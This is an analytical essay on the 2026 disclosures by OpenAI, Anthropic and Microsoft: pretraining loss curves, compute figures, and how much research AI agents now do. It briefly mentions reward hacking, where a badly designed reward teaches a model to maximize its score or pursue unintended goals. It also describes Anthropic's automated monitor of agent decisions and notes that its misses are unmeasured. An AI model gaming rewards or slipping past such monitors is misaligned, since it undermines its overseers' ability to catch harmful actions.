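Some outsiders had nevertheless used public benchmarks to reach the right general explanation. Epoch AI dated the faster rise in capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models. At that time, labs were doing more reinforcement learning, using more compute to answer each question and training models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI could not determine how much each change had contributed, and the loss record does not show this either. But the record does make better pretraining an unlikely cause of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025.

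### The sevenfold acceleration

OpenAI published figures for 13 models, and METR's staff analysed them within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses by release date and fitted two connected straight lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

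If a lab multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, a scaling law alone predicts that each year's reduction in loss will be smaller than the last. OpenAI's reductions grew instead, so it must have increased its compute much faster than before, found better methods, or both.

Loss fell unevenly during the slow period. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, that drop took less than four months, which is faster than the 2026 rate. Counting from early 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5, it took about a year, which is roughly half the 2026 rate. The ratio of seven therefore compares 2026 with a period when loss was mostly flat, and release dates are a rough guide to when the progress happened.

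gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued on the forum LessWrong that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used computing power that had been growing in the meantime. gw did not claim that this was definitely true, but thought that anyone proposing a more dramatic cause should first show why it was wrong.

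OpenAI broadly agrees. In a footnote, Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. He added that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If much of the 2026 improvement was delayed work, the average should include the plateau. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model, which OpenAI had by autumn 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's figure for the slow period, rather than seven times.

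Measured capabilities did not accelerate nearly as sharply. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 14 points a year. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's period began six months before the break in the loss trend. Still, outsiders working from test scores had come within about 15% of OpenAI's figure, though they could not see the change in pretraining.

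More worryingly, Pachocki thought AI could bring an avalanche of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it had in mathematics. He based this on an analogy between the two fields, but accepted that deep learning relies more on experiments, which take time and chips. If he is right, the trend before 2026 will be a poor guide to later progress.

### Weaknesses in the data

As in 2023, OpenAI measured loss on a snapshot of its private code, which outsiders cannot inspect or use without the company's permission. Loss on code also depends on how much code a lab trains on, so if OpenAI put more code into its 2026 training data, its models would have improved more on this test than at predicting other text. Pachocki chose the dataset because it was the one OpenAI relied on most, and conceded that it was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

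Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small. For example, near-copies of the test code might have got into later training data, or AI agents might have written some of the snapshot in a style that newer models predict easily. OpenAI could test for an artefact by publishing losses on a second set of text.

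A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might also have distorted the record. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model would have an average loss of 910 ÷ 950 = 0.958. A model that scored 0.904 with the new tokenizer would then be considerably better than GPT-4, even though 0.904 is close to GPT-4's 0.91.

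Part of the plateau could therefore be an illusion. The conclusion that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved is less certain for the period from GPT-4 to GPT-4o than for the period from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in the later period. The 2024 tokenizer switch cannot explain the fall in 2026.

Nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the minimum is 0.3, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.6, the same drop removed almost half. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the minimum, even as smaller reductions bring larger gains in ability.

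### What loss leaves out

The most serious limitation is that loss measures only pretraining. Pachocki said so himself, noting that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's models to illustrate the problem. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

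| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who had only the loss figures would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, but it scored 12 points below o3. IT之家 reports a similar mismatch at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

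Kaplan said in summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. An upper bound would be more useful to anyone worried about danger. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers do not regard a low score as proof that a model is accurate.

Kaplan used these numbers to argue against a limit based on loss alone. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. It could also push labs towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score or pursue goals nobody intended. This is a strong objection to a single limit but a weaker one to publishing the figures, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in the same post.

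### Microsoft's figure and Anthropic's curve

Microsoft was the first to follow OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Suleyman explains that the comparison is fair because Microsoft ran its model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and both companies use the same tokenizer.

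With a common scale, outsiders can estimate how far apart two labs are. MAI-2 was 0.059 behind the model that began solving open mathematics problems. At METR's 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, that is about four and a half months of progress in pretraining. The result is also some evidence against an artefact, because a second company's model scored well below the level of OpenAI's 2025 models on the same data. Microsoft's close partnership with OpenAI makes this evidence weaker.

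Most labs could not produce a comparable number even if they wanted to. They do not have OpenAI's code, and they use other tokenizers. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which spreads the total loss over the bytes of the original file:

bits per byte = (L × T) / (B × ln 2)

T is the number of tokens, B is the number of bytes, and L uses natural logarithms. A tokenizer that makes fewer, longer tokens lowers T and raises L, so the effects cancel out. Labs would still need a test set that all of them could use and none had trained on.

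On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve "in kind", covering Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the curve's shape with that of OpenAI's, but not its height, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units. A forecaster can therefore check whether progress sped up at both companies, but cannot tell which has the better base model.

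### Why other labs may hold back

Before Anthropic published, several people had explained why it might not. Mowshowitz thought securities law was a plausible obstacle. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and by his account the company was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which rules and cautious lawyers limit what a newly listed company says in public. He also mentioned Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue if the registration document for a share offering left out something important. If Anthropic published its losses two weeks after the offering, investors could ask why its registration document, the S-1, had not included them. They might then challenge every choice behind the figures.

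Anthropic published ten days before the quiet period was due to end, so the law evidently did not prevent disclosure, though it may have affected what the company was willing to include. The risk Mowshowitz described would also apply to other labs that sell shares to the public.

Securities law can make disclosures more credible, too. Anthropic said in its S-1, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is very sceptical of Anthropic's later announcement of the delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. But it accepts that something in the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Companies take no comparable risk with a blog post about a model that outsiders cannot see.

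Competition remains the more general obstacle. A lab may attract staff and investors by publishing a steep curve, but it would reveal a problem by publishing one that has flattened. OpenAI released its record after nine months of rapid improvement. Releasing it earlier, during the plateau, would have settled an argument in a way that hurt the company. If other labs behave similarly, outsiders will see more good curves than bad ones.

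Before Anthropic published its own figures, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, argued that OpenAI's release proved such figures could not be very commercially sensitive. This goes too far, since Pachocki accepted that the release had a downside. Calvin also suspected that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained the equivalent numbers. If he was right, Anthropic removed the numbers because they might help competitors, then published them within a month.

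### Anthropic's compute figure

On the day Kaplan's post appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some used far less. Forecasters had wanted this information for years. McCandlish also said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude took to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the total includes post-training.

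That is less than five times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, more than three years later. McCandlish concluded that better algorithms contributed a lot to recent gains. Those improvements would have inflated any compute estimate that outsiders based on benchmark scores.

The statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could be above the line. He thought Opus 5.5 was probably above it too, and that several earlier Opus models were probably below it.

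Even so, it weakens rules that identify dangerous models by their compute. The threshold in California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, would miss most of the Claude models released this year. McCandlish said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. More generally, backslashN said that plans for international agreements often rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters. If a lab can reach the frontier with a modest training run, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than those plans assume.

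McCandlish, who had defended the redactions in METR's report a month earlier, acknowledged that this disclosure also carried a competitive disadvantage, but he thought the subject had become too important to keep secret. The figure is only an upper limit, rounded to a power of ten, yet it corrected a widespread error, which suggests that outsiders can learn a lot from one rough number.

### How much of their research AI does

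Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of model development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. OpenAI and Anthropic both began publishing figures on this in September 2026.

OpenAI's first report described how heavily its researchers were using coding agents. By mid-August, the researchers were logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents were still working fewer hours than people. OpenAI also called for AI companies to be legally required to disclose this kind of progress.

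The next report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, came out in November and estimated how often the agents succeed on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

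Some of the increase may come from people learning what to delegate, as OpenAI warned. If researchers stop giving agents work that agents usually fail at, the success rate will rise without any improvement in the model. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* also points out that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster.

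In staff interviews, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although the models helped carry them out. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights. These accounts fit Pachocki's footnote, which described AI's contribution to the 2026 acceleration as real but secondary.

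According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic used a different measure, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. The figure is based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates closely with people, but none had reached AL5.

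Comparing OpenAI's 46% with Anthropic's 26% cannot show which company has automated more, because OpenAI measured how often agents succeed at tasks of a certain length, while Anthropic measured the share of its work that reaches a certain level of automation. Anthropic also did its own grading, using Slack messages and other internal documents that outsiders cannot read.

Anthropic reported that in August an automated monitor checked over a billion decisions by its agents and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. Few system cards give this sense of scale. But the figures do not include the number of harmful actions that both systems missed, which an outsider would need to judge whether the monitoring works.

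### Naam's argument that forecasts ran too far ahead

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google to criticise well-known forecasts. He calculated that AI agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, while those inside Google do so on tasks that take about 9 minutes. Projections that combine the Epoch Capabilities Index with METR's time horizons gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of a very rapid takeoff, was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam says the gap widened between June and October.

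Naam's estimate of a 16-minute 80% time horizon for OpenAI is plausible. Fitting METR's time-horizon formula to OpenAI's two published success rates, and treating the tasks as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives the same 80% horizon and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours in February, so the real-world horizon is much shorter by either standard.

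Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, whereas a specialist who already knows the code may finish up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this but notes that the gap is larger than tenfold. He also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so his estimate depends partly on his own adjustments.

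Naam argues well that forecasters should not read benchmark horizons as the length of job an AI agent can do in a real lab, but his case that the danger is further away is weaker. An agent that fails at most long tasks can still speed up research if a person gives it many short tasks and checks its work. METR's assessment, which relied on Anthropic's capability scores instead of task lengths, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

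The cause of that improvement is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR had attributed most of it to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. The two findings may be compatible, because spending also covers staff and experiments, but readers would need the redacted evidence to judge.

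Before Anthropic released its loss curve and compute figure, Naam called its redactions irresponsible and praised OpenAI for setting the standard on transparency. His own article shows what disclosure makes possible, since without the two companies' success rates he could have argued only that benchmarks might be misleading.

### What OpenAI still withholds

Pachocki's post does not include the parameter count, number of training tokens or training compute for any model on the graph. It also does not describe the models' training data or how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did after pretraining. OpenAI has let Microsoft use the test set but has not released it.

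Compute is the most important omission for forecasting. In 2023 OpenAI plotted loss against compute but removed the units, and in 2026 it plotted loss against time and left compute out. With either graph, outsiders cannot tell how much of an improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Suppose lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken 100 times GPT-4's compute with the methods of 2022. OpenAI could have used 100 times the compute, or 5 times as much with methods 20 times as efficient, and the published losses would be the same.

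The difference matters for forecasts. If OpenAI relied mainly on better methods, progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research, with little sign of it in chip sales or satellite images. Anthropic's statement about compute points towards better methods in its own case. OpenAI has not published even an upper limit on its compute.
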